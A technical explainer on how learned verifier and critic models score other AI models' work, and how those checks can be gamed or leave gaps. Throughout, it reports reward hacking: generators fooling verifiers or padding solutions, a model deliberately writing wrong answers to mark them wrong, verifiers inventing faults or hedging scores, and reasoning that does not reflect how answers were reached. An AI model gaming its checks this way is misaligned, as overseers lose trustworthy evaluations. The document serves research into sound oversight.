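# Gaming and coverage gaps in learned verifier and critic models for AI

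## What verifiers and critics do, and how they fail

A learned verifier is a language model that judges another model's work and returns a verdict or a score. The other model, the generator, may write answers, proofs or code, or carry out actions on a computer. A critic describes the work's faults in words. (Reinforcement learning has an unrelated "critic", a function that estimates future reward, which is not discussed below.) "Checking model" means either a verifier or a critic where the difference does not matter. Developers build checking models because generators produce more than people have time to read, and because many tasks come without an answer key or a test suite. But a checking model is itself trained, and flaws in its reward, its labels or what it sees of the work end up in its verdicts.

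### One flawed solution and its verdicts

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, show a school problem of the kind their human labellers graded. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5; what is the numerator? The answer is 14. Here is an invented solution of the sort a generator might write:

1. Let the numerator be x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
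2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7.
4. So x = 14.

Step 3 is wrong because the 2 has to multiply the 7 as well. Step 4 is also wrong, since 5x = 6x − 7 gives x = 7. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct.

| Kind of check | Result on this solution |
|---|---|
| Verdict on the final answer | Correct |
| Verdict on each step | Correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect |
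| Critique | Step 3 doubles 3x but not the 7; the right-hand side should be 6x − 14. Step 4 does not follow from step 3. |

Verdicts and critiques overlap. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes verifiers that answer one yes-or-no question about the final answer, verifiers that label every step, and verifiers that write a rationale before each label. A verdict is easy to compare with a known label or turn into a number. A person or the generator can use a critique to see what to repair, but somebody then has to decide whether the fault it describes is real.

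### From answer keys to step labels

The early work came largely from OpenAI. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on grade-school math problems, sampled 100 solutions per training problem, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. At test time the generator wrote 100 candidates and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest, which helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. The label ignores the reasoning, so the solution above would have entered the training data as a correct example. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that such cases occur.

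In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned critic models on human-written critiques of summaries. To test whether machine critiques help people, they had labellers write summaries containing a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers then looked for faults, some with the help of eight model-written critiques. Those shown the critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without them. The share of complaints that the summary's author judged valid was nearly the same (71% against 73%), so the labellers were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

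Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model puts into words every fault it can detect. They compared two ways of picking the better of two answers from the same generator. One used the model's own yes-or-no score for whether an answer has a flaw. The other used its written critiques, which a human (or, on synthetic tasks, an exact checker) judged for validity. The score picked better than the critiques on summaries and on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, while the critiques picked better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries stayed roughly constant as the models grew. Saunders and colleagues suggest that models may have relevant knowledge they do not articulate. They also suggest that a model can base its score on a labeller's writing style, guessing that this labeller tends to make mistakes, without detecting a particular fault. Better training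 could teach a model to articulate hidden knowledge, but under the second explanation there may be none to articulate.

Lightman and colleagues replaced the single label for a whole solution with one label per step. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 learned to predict the marks. Such a model is called a process reward model. Its score for a solution is the probability that every step is right, computed as the product of the step probabilities. With made-up figures of 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.90 for four steps, the product is about 0.09, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Using this score to choose among many candidate solutions solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning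 with Reward Models*, report 72.4% for the matching outcome verifier. The two verifiers had different training data, which makes the comparison less reliable, but a smaller experiment on identical data also favoured step labels.

Newer verifiers often reason at length before giving a verdict, and they cover more than arithmetic. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to check each step of proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores the steps of answers that draw on retrieved documents, where a step can fail in its logic or its evidence. It then uses the scores to train the generator.

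Besides providing a reward during training, a checking model can act as a filter once the generator is deployed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. A checking model can also assist a human reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer deployed at OpenAI, which followed earlier research such as CriticGPT, a critic for code. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day.

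### How a score turns into behaviour

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The trainer samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each, and adjusts the model's weights to make the token choices in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. In GRPO, a widely used version, each answer's effect on the update depends on its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four scores 1 and the others score 0, the first has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each.

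For a score on the complete answer, the objective that Liu and colleagues give comes down to maximising

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

R is the score of answer y to prompt x, and E averages over the answers the generator currently produces. The KL term, scaled by β, penalises the generator (π_θ) for moving far from a reference model (π_ref), usually the generator's own starting version.

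The true quality of an answer affects this expression only through R. If R checks only the final answer, the solution about the fraction receives full reward, and the update makes its tokens more probable, including those in the two algebra slips. The KL penalty limits how far the generator moves, but it penalizes real improvement as well as exploitation.

### False acceptances and false alarms

A checking model makes a false acceptance when it passes a flawed output. It raises a false alarm when it rejects a sound output or, if it is a critic, when it reports a fault that doesn't exist. How much either error matters depends heavily on how common flaws are in the outputs being checked.

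A verifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how many of the outputs it checks are flawed, so a precision figure is incomplete without that proportion. For example, a verifier might catch 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. If 5% of 1,000 outputs are flawed, it catches 40 of the 50 flawed outputs and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags (30%) are correct, despite its 80% catch rate, but just 10 of the 865 outputs it passes (1.2%) are flawed. If half of the 1,000 outputs are flawed, 400 of its 450 flags (89%) are correct, but 18% of the outputs it passes are flawed.

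The acceptable balance also depends on where the checking model sits. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the reward used to train a code generator can afford to be over-sensitive, since the priority there is to catch as many mistakes as possible, whereas developers will stop using a reviewer that keeps crying wolf. They want a comment to reach a developer only if it is likely to repay the attention it takes:

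P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For the 135 flags, this formula gives a break-even point of about 46 minutes saved per real find, assuming that checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. Catching a security hole could plausibly save that much time, but catching a typo could not.

Adding a second check reduces false acceptances but increases false alarms. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) formalizes this tradeoff for a person questioning a model, where each extra check guards against a false claim but also gives a true one another chance to fail. If an output must pass two verifiers like the one above, and their errors are independent, only 2 of the 50 flawed outputs get through, but the number of sound outputs rejected rises from 95 to about 180. These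 figures depend heavily on the errors being independent, which may not be the case for two models with similar training.

### Gaming from either side

Reward gaming, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without doing better at the task the reward stands for. It requires only a difference between reward and task and a training process strong enough to exploit it, so it can happen without the model intending it. When the checker is a learned model, both the model being checked and the checker itself can game their rewards.

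The checking model can game the reward it is trained on. Suppose a verifier is trained on the 1,000 outputs with 50 flaws and rewarded for the share of its verdicts that are right. The verifier in the example gets 895 verdicts right, while one that passes everything gets 950 right. Training on that reward therefore favours a verifier that catches no flaws, without any exploit by the generator. *LeanPRM* guards against a related failure, in which the verdict doesn't follow from the model's own analysis, by giving zero reward whenever the verdict contradicts the model's step labels.

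The generator can also game the checking model, and this can happen before anyone trains the generator on a score. When Cobbe and colleagues let a 6-billion-parameter verifier choose among more and more candidates, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then fell. They attribute the fall to the wider search finding solutions that fool the verifier. Reinforcement learning searches much more extensively and trains the generator to produce more of whatever scores well. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which generators trained on step-level rewards padded their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, which raised the reward without improving the answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace such failures to the way an evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive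 the same score. If the fabrication is easier to produce, training makes the generator more likely to produce it.

Any labelled set with enough flawed outputs will expose a verifier that passes everything. But if a generator has learned to fool a verifier, the verifier may still score as well as ever on a test set collected earlier, because the outputs that fool it are new. Trębacz and colleagues, who use the same underlying model to generate and review code, say there is no clean way to measure directly whether the model is learning to evade its own checks. As a proxy, they compare how often authors change the code after a review comment: 46% of the time for code the generator wrote and 53% for human code. They find this reassuring, but the proxy counts only comments the reviewer made, so it misses any fault the reviewer didn't flag.

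### Gaps that need no incentive

Some faults get through because the checking model never examined the part that contained them. Inspection coverage is the share of the relevant content, and of the relevant kinds of error, that a checking model examines. In the four-line solution, the model checked only one line, so its verdict of "correct" is true of the final answer, 14, but doesn't cover steps 3 and 4. This gap in coverage involves no gaming.

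According to Trębacz and colleagues, most earlier automated code reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding text, and they often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the codebase. No training reward could have fixed this, because the evidence was not in the input. When the team gave a GPT-5 model access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

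A gap can also lie in what a model has learned to notice, which makes it harder to see. A blind spot is a kind of error that a checking model systematically misses. A verifier that catches 40 of 50 flaws might miss the other ten by chance, or it might miss them because all ten are mistakes in units, the one kind of error it can't catch. Its catch rate is 80% in both cases. A second verifier with the same blind spot would also miss all ten unit errors and could add false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that average performance can hide systematic failures. They would admit a model as a checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim has a bound that holds whatever the other side does. An 80% catch rate on one generator's ordinary output is not such a bound. If the generator is trained against that verifier, it will be penalized for every kind of mistake except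 unit errors.

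## Rewarding a verifier for correct verdicts

The simplest way to train a verifier is to reward it for agreeing with an expert. Both score the same proof, and the reward rises as the verifier's score gets closer to the expert's. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a verifier this way and then repaired its reward. The verifier grades proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which often have no final answer to check against a key.

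### The score reward

The team collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1. A sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the scoring rules, writes an analysis of any faults it finds, and ends with a score of its own. Its reward is

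R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's. A format reward of 1 or 0 multiplies this, so a response that lacks an analysis or a score in the required form earns nothing.

A verifier earns 1 for matching the mathematician's score exactly, 0.5 for missing it by one level, and 0 for calling a fatally flawed proof perfect. The reward doesn't depend on the verifier's analysis. Shao and colleagues point out that a verifier can therefore give a flawed proof the right score, invent the faults and still earn the full reward. If a mathematician gave 0 to the four-line solution about the fraction, a verifier that also gave 0 would earn 1 even if the only fault it reported was in step 2, which is correct.

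### What a guess earns

The formula has another weakness, which follows from its arithmetic and not from anything Shao and colleagues report. Suppose that 40% of the proofs have the label 0, 30% have 0.5 and 30% have 1. A verifier that always answers 0.5, without reading anything, earns on average

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65

Always answering 0, the most common label, earns 0.55, and always answering 1 earns 0.45. The median label is the best fixed answer because it minimises the average distance to the labels.

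The same incentive applies when the verifier does read the proof but remains unsure. If it gives probability p₀ to the label 0 and p₁ to the label 1, the expected reward for answering 0.5 is higher than for answering 0 by 0.5 − p₀, and higher than for answering 1 by 0.5 − p₁. So 0.5 is the best answer unless p₀ or p₁ is above 0.5. Suppose the verifier gives a proof a 45% chance of being perfect, a 45% chance of being fatally flawed, and a 10% chance of having minor errors. Answering 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.55, against 0.50 for either extreme. A user would read that score as "sound, with minor errors", even though the verifier gave that label the lowest probability.

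Rewarding only exact matches would remove the incentive to give middling scores, but the best fixed answer would then be the most common label. This reward would also penalize passing a fatally flawed proof no more than overlooking a small omission. Under either reward, GRPO makes it hard to correct a verifier that has settled on one score. If every sampled verdict on a proof is 0.5, every advantage is zero and the score reward provides no training signal.

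With only two labels, the pull is simply towards the more common one, as it was for the verifier that passed all 1,000 outputs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained models of under 10 billion parameters both to answer maths questions and to judge the answers. Early in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, only about 10% of its answers were right, so the pull was towards calling everything wrong. The expected verdict reward is proportional to

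a · P₁ + (1 − a) · P₂

where a is the share of right answers, P₁ is the model's accuracy on right answers and P₂ its accuracy on wrong ones. While a stays below one half, as it did throughout that run, the model gains by trading accuracy on right answers for accuracy on wrong ones. Yang and colleagues' remedy was to keep one right and one wrong answer per question. On balanced test sets from five maths benchmarks, this gave an average verdict accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 74.9% for random sampling and 77.4% for random sampling with rewards reweighted to offset the imbalance.

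### Checking the analysis as well as the score

Balanced labels do nothing about invented faults. For those, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model that judges the verifier's analysis. They built it into training in four steps:

1. They trained a first verifier on the format and score rewards alone.
2. Mathematicians rated that verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score.
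3. They trained the meta-verifier by reinforcement learning to predict those ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, describes what is wrong with the analysis, and then rates it.
4. They retrained the verifier with the meta-verifier's rating, R_meta, as a third factor in the reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the three parts are multiplied, a correct score no longer makes up for an analysis that lists only false faults. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Since each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, the share of analyses rated below 1 fell from somewhere between 15% and 30% to between 4% and 8%.

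However, the meta-verifier that produced both averages also supplied the training reward. Training against a rating normally raises it, whether the analyses improve or only become better suited to that rater. Mathematicians' ratings of analyses from before and after the change would distinguish the two, but Shao and colleagues report only the meta-verifier's ratings.

### What the meta-verifier lets through

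The rubric for these ratings, in the paper's appendix, covers only the faults reported in an analysis. The rating is 0 if every reported fault is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It is 1 if all are valid or none are reported, but is reduced to 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit the reported faults. An analysis with no reported faults counts as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof.

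The table applies these rules to an invented proof with two fatal gaps and one minor omission. The proof's correct score is 0. The table assumes the meta-verifier follows the rubric perfectly.

| What the analysis reports | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three faults | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One fatal gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One fatal gap and one invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
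| Invented faults only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The minor omission only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reward penalises an omitted fault only if the omission changes the score. An analysis that reports one fatal gap gets the same reward as one that reports all three faults. Reporting more can lower the expected reward, because an additional fault halves the rating if it is unfounded and adds nothing if it is real. The safest strategy is therefore to report only the fault most likely to be real. This is harmless when only the verdict is needed, but not when a person or a generator will use the analysis to repair the proof. This incentive also makes it unclear how much of the rise to 0.96 came from reporting fewer unfounded faults and how much from reporting fewer faults overall.

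The extra factor also changes which guess earns the most reward. With the 40/30/30 labels, a verifier that always reports no faults and answers 0.5 now earns 0.325, because its score doesn't fit its analysis. If it answers 1 instead, it earns 0.45. The best strategy that requires no reading is therefore now to pass everything rather than to answer 0.5. An accurate verifier still earns 1, so training has plenty of room to improve on either guess.

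Other rubrics do cover omissions. The prompt in *ScalePRM* includes a check for errors the verifier missed in steps it called correct, and it treats a correct label with a wrong or incomplete explanation as a fault. DeepSeek's approach has still spread to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), an account of training a Nemotron model for olympiad mathematics. Its meta-verification prompt closely matches DeepSeek's wording and also puts the reported defects first, although the recipe uses the prompt only to generate fine-tuning examples.

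Nothing comparable checks the meta-verifier. It was trained with the same kind of format and score rewards as the first verifier, so it can also give the right rating for invented reasons and does best by hedging when unsure. Shao and colleagues justify stopping at this level by arguing that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one. This is plausible, because a reader who overlooked the slip in step 3 of the fraction problem could still confirm it once somebody pointed to the 7. But the argument covers only faults that the verifier reports. To judge omissions, the meta-verifier would have to grade the proof from scratch, and its task would no longer be easier. Shao and colleagues also trained the final verifier on both tasks, so one model does both and may bring the same blind spots to each.

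### Labelling new proofs without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade and scoring them by hand became slow, so Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The verifier writes n independent analyses of each new proof. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most assessments confirm its findings. If at least k valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label. If no analysis finds a valid fault, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to mathematicians or are dropped.

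Repetition helps with chance errors. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of catching a particular flaw, at least one of 16 independent analyses will catch it 97% of the time. If a single assessment wrongly confirms an invented fault 20% of the time, a majority of five independent assessments will do so only about 6% of the time. (These rates are made up.)

If the verifier has a blind spot, all 16 analyses miss the error and the flawed proof still receives the label 1. The proof also receives a 1 if the verifier finds a real flaw but the meta-verifier consistently fails to follow the objection. Either way, the next verifier trains on a false label, which teaches it to accept that kind of error. Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement with expert judgment, but they give no figure and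 no breakdown by type of error.

The verifier also rewards the generator, which must write a proof and then assess it by the same rules. The generator's reward, provided the format is right, is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (reward for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment's share of the reward depends on matching the verifier's score and passing meta-verification. A generator that writes a worthless proof and accurately rates it as worthless can earn 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect earns 0. But accuracy is measured against the verifier's score, so if the verifier gives a flawed proof a perfect score and the generator does too, the reward is 1.

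Some of the results have the same circularity. On 91 in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the grader was DeepSeek's own verifier, and only DeepSeek's generator had trained against that type of grader. The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded the proofs. For each problem, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them until one passed 64 separate verifications or it had completed 16 rounds. It fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 verifications, and on the others the model usually identified genuine faults in its own proofs. So the verdicts appear reliable when the system repeats them 64 times on its best work, but we can infer little from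 this about how often a single verdict accepts a flawed proof.

### What verdict-only rewards do to the reasons

DeepSeek's first verifier produced fairly good analyses even before training rewarded them. Other experiments, which compared models' reasons with human ones, found more damage from rewarding verdicts alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained Qwen3 models of 14 and 30 billion parameters to choose the better of two responses and list their reasons. The team split human annotators' explanations into separate points and measured the share of those points that appeared in the model's list. Training on the verdict alone lowered this share from 0.25 to 0.21. The proportion of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. According to Wang and colleagues, the model replaced laborious checking with easier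 cues that earned nearly the same reward.

They then multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons. The share of human points recovered rose to 0.37, and one-sided praise almost vanished. Verdicts also improved, with the 14-billion-parameter model averaging 82.9% on two benchmarks of difficult comparisons, up from 76.8% with the verdict reward alone. On creative writing, which used different annotators, the gain in reasons over the untrained model was much smaller, from 0.24 to 0.25. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

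This reward treats omissions differently from DeepSeek's. It adds up credit for the model's reasons that match human ones, with more credit for matches early in the list, and divides the total by the number of human reasons, so every human reason the model leaves out lowers the reward. This requires a written human explanation for every training example.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to university-level proofs. Experts recorded each proof's first fatal error and any minor errors before it. A meta-verifier then compared a verifier's analysis with this record, which is much easier than judging the analysis unaided, and agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. A rejection earns 1 if the verifier finds all the recorded errors, 0.75 if it finds the fatal one but misses minor ones, and 0.5 if its verdict is right but its reasons are poor, while a wrong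 verdict earns 0. This scheme penalises omissions, but it penalises invented errors less than DeepSeek's product does, since a correct rejection supported only by invented errors still earns half the reward.

Kong and colleagues used these marks to test eleven models on 888 proofs. The models' average accuracy on invalid proofs was about 57% when only verdicts counted, and 12.3 points lower when reasons counted too. A correct rejection with imperfect reasons loses at most half a mark, so at least about 25 of those 57 points, or more than two in five correct rejections, must have come from rejections whose reasons didn't fully match the experts'. This may be a minor flaw in mathematics if the verdict is right, but a security reviewer that rejects code for the wrong reason can lead the developer to fix the wrong line.

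*R-Align* (2026) reports similar rates for models that judge which of two responses people prefer. Across three benchmarks, RRM-32B picked the right response but gave an unsound explanation in 37% to 62% of cases, and Qwen3-14B did so in 20% to 40%. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, identified the unsound explanations by comparing them with reference judgments.

Rewarding reasons also seems to improve verdicts on proofs, though the evidence is limited. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier with each reward and tested it on 94 held-out proofs. Its accuracy on invalid proofs was 67.3% with the verdict reward and 72.1% with the reward that included reasons, a difference of fewer than five proofs. Changes to the training data had larger effects. Adding difficult proofs, most of them flawed, raised accuracy on invalid proofs to 79.8% but cut accuracy on valid ones from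 66.1% to 56.8%. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs then raised accuracy on valid proofs to 81.4% and lowered accuracy on invalid ones by about three points.

### Noise when the verdict is right or wrong

Rewarding correct yes-or-no verdicts reinforces a lot of bad reasoning, even without deliberate gaming. Yang and colleagues point out that a maths answer is rarely right by luck, whereas a guessed verdict is right half the time. Suppose a model analyses 60% of answers properly and guesses on the other 40%. It will give the right verdict 80% of the time, and a quarter of the rewarded analyses will be unsound. Reinforcement learning makes these more likely along with the sound ones.

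Their remedy estimates the quality of a critique (an analysis that ends in a verdict) from the revisions it leads to. The model receives the question, the original answer and the critique, and writes n revised answers. If k of them are correct, the critique earns a bonus of 0.1 × k/n if it called the original answer correct, or 0.7 × k/n if it called it wrong. This bonus is added to the 0.7 for a correct verdict. Two critiques that both correctly reject an answer can therefore earn different rewards, from 0.7 if none of the revisions are correct to 1.4 if all of them are.

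More revisions give a less noisy estimate but take more computation, and Yang and colleagues ran the method only with n = 1. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B improved at both answering and judging. The bonus as defined has its own flaw, however, because it depends on the verdict but not on whether the verdict is right. If a critique wrongly rejects a correct answer and the revision keeps the answer anyway, the critique still earns 0.7. A critique that rightly accepts the same answer can earn at most 0.8, so there is almost no penalty for a false alarm.

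Yang and colleagues also saw a cruder exploit when they rewarded only correct verdicts and had the model judge new answers it generated during training. The model seemed to write wrong answers deliberately, which is easy, and then mark them all wrong. Training on a fixed set of answers worked better there. When they rewarded correct answers as well as correct verdicts, new answers worked better than fixed ones.

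### Whether outcome rewards produce checkable reasoning

A person may want to read a verifier's reasoning before trusting its verdict. That is useful only if the reasoning affected the verdict and is clear enough to follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested both properties in generators trained only on whether their final answers were right. To measure the effect of the reasoning, they cut it off after each token and checked how far the model already favoured its eventual answer:

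CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of that answer after the first k of T reasoning tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they match. Each distribution here covers two outcomes, "this answer" and "any other". A CIR near 0 means the model's answer was set before it started reasoning. A separate measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear. A second model reads the reasoning with the stated answer removed, then predicts the answer once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two predictions agree.

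Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. Training improved overall accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. The model had learned to do those tasks, but its written reasoning did not show how it did them.

Fine-tuning on 64 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised sufficiency to about 0.65 on eight tasks with almost no sufficient reasoning, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could game the sufficiency reward by restating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed these restatements and measured again.

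These results may not carry over to verifiers, because Yu and colleagues trained generators and chose tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no ones. A verdict has only two or three possible values, so the second model's two predictions would often agree by chance. A sufficiency reward also doesn't require the reasoning to be true. An analysis that invents a fatal gap in a proof still points unambiguously to a score of 0, so the reward would leave DeepSeek's original loophole open.

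## Rewarding a critic for the faults it reports

A critic can report any number of faults, whereas a verifier returns a single verdict, so the critic has another way to raise its reward. If real faults add to the reward and false ones subtract nothing, the critic can only gain by reporting more.

### What one more claim is worth

Suppose somebody plants one bug in a program, and the critic earns 1 if any of its claims describes that bug. Each claim has a 15% chance of doing so, independently of the others, and is otherwise false. (These figures are invented.) The chance that n claims catch the bug is

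1 − 0.85ⁿ

If a program has one fault and each claim a critic makes has an independent 15% chance of identifying it, four claims catch the fault 48% of the time and twelve claims 86%. When the critic is rewarded only for catching the fault, the longer critique earns almost twice as much reward on average, although the critic is no better at analyzing the code and about ten of the twelve claims are false. The extra claims raise its recall, the share of real faults it reports, while its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, stays at 15%.

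A charge for false claims sets a limit. If each one costs c, the expected reward is

1 − 0.85ⁿ − 0.85 · c · n

The nth claim helps only if all the earlier ones missed, so it adds 0.15 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ to the chance of a catch. Its average penalty is 0.85c, which is 0.0425 when c is 0.05. The eighth claim adds 0.048, slightly more than the penalty, but the ninth adds only 0.041, so the best number of claims is 8.

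| Charge per false claim | Best number of claims | Chance of catching the bug | Average number of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 100% | No limit |
| 0.02 | 14 | 90% | 11.9 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 73% | 6.8 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 48% | 3.4 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The right penalty for a false claim depends on how much trouble the claim causes the reader, but the best number of claims also depends on how often the code has a bug. If only one program in five contains the bug and the critic can't tell which, its first claim is right 3% of the time. Even with a penalty of 0.05, that claim loses more on average (0.0485) than it earns (0.03), so the critic scores best by making no claims. A critic trained only on buggy programs would presumably still make eight.

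### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI ran the founding experiment in 2024 with models from the GPT-4 family, so its results are now history and a poor guide to what current critics can do. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a critic that quotes passages from a model-written answer and attaches a comment to each. The critics that Saunders and colleagues built had learned by imitating human critiques. CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques, mostly of Python code:

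1. A contractor edits a model-written answer to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the edited code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor compares four critiques, three from models and one made from the contractor's own bug description. Each gets marks from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it reports the planted bug, whether it misses other severe problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
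4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The rule in step 2 is fairly loose. If the three tries are independent, a bug that the critic catches half the time passes the test 88% of the time, and one that it catches 95% of the time still passes 14% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it still made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the contractors' critic twice during the project so that the bugs got harder as the critic improved.

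CriticGPT's reward penalises false claims only implicitly, through contractors' overall ratings. The instructions told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. The results suggest that the penalty was quite large. Before the team added any search, reinforcement learning had produced a conservative critic with high precision, and on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues give ChatGPT's greater training compute as a second reason for this difference. The critic still had an incentive to write long lists, because throughout the project critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

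### Why the planted bugs mattered

The team also trained critics only on comparisons of unmodified code. These did much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs, although this result comes from automated evaluations that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier ratings led to a worse reward model, and therefore a worse critic. Two contractors comparing the same critiques often disagreed about which was better, and agreed more when they had a description of a known bug to refer to.

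Without a known bug to look for, a rater may struggle to check an obscure claim, overlook a severe fault that every critique misses, or let style sway the comparison. Many unmodified answers also have no severe fault, so the critic has little to find. Planting a bug gives the rater one fault that the critique should report. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no such reference, so its rubric could penalise invented faults but not omitted ones. CriticGPT's raters can notice an omission, at least of the bug that the contractor planted.

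### What CriticGPT found

McAleese and colleagues compared the critic with human reviewers on held-out inserted bugs and on natural errors from ChatGPT's training data. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the model's critique more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. The model also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, which is firmer evidence because style can influence a preference. Earlier raters had already caught all of the natural errors, so the 63% result is weak evidence about errors that people tend to miss.

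CriticGPT invented more bugs and raised more nitpicks than the human reviewers did, though fewer than ChatGPT. In one published example, a function is supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's path starts with that text. CriticGPT correctly objects that files in a similarly named folder would also pass. In the same critique, it warns that opening the file in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities, which McAleese and colleagues concede overstates the problem.

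Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false claims and nitpicks, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. No setting of CriticGPT alone was as comprehensive with so few false claims and nitpicks.

The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. Where the critic raised an issue, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they reported that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor marks to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap shows that the critic was useful for finding answers to recheck, but some of it may come from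 persuasion, since the contractors had just read a complaint about each answer.

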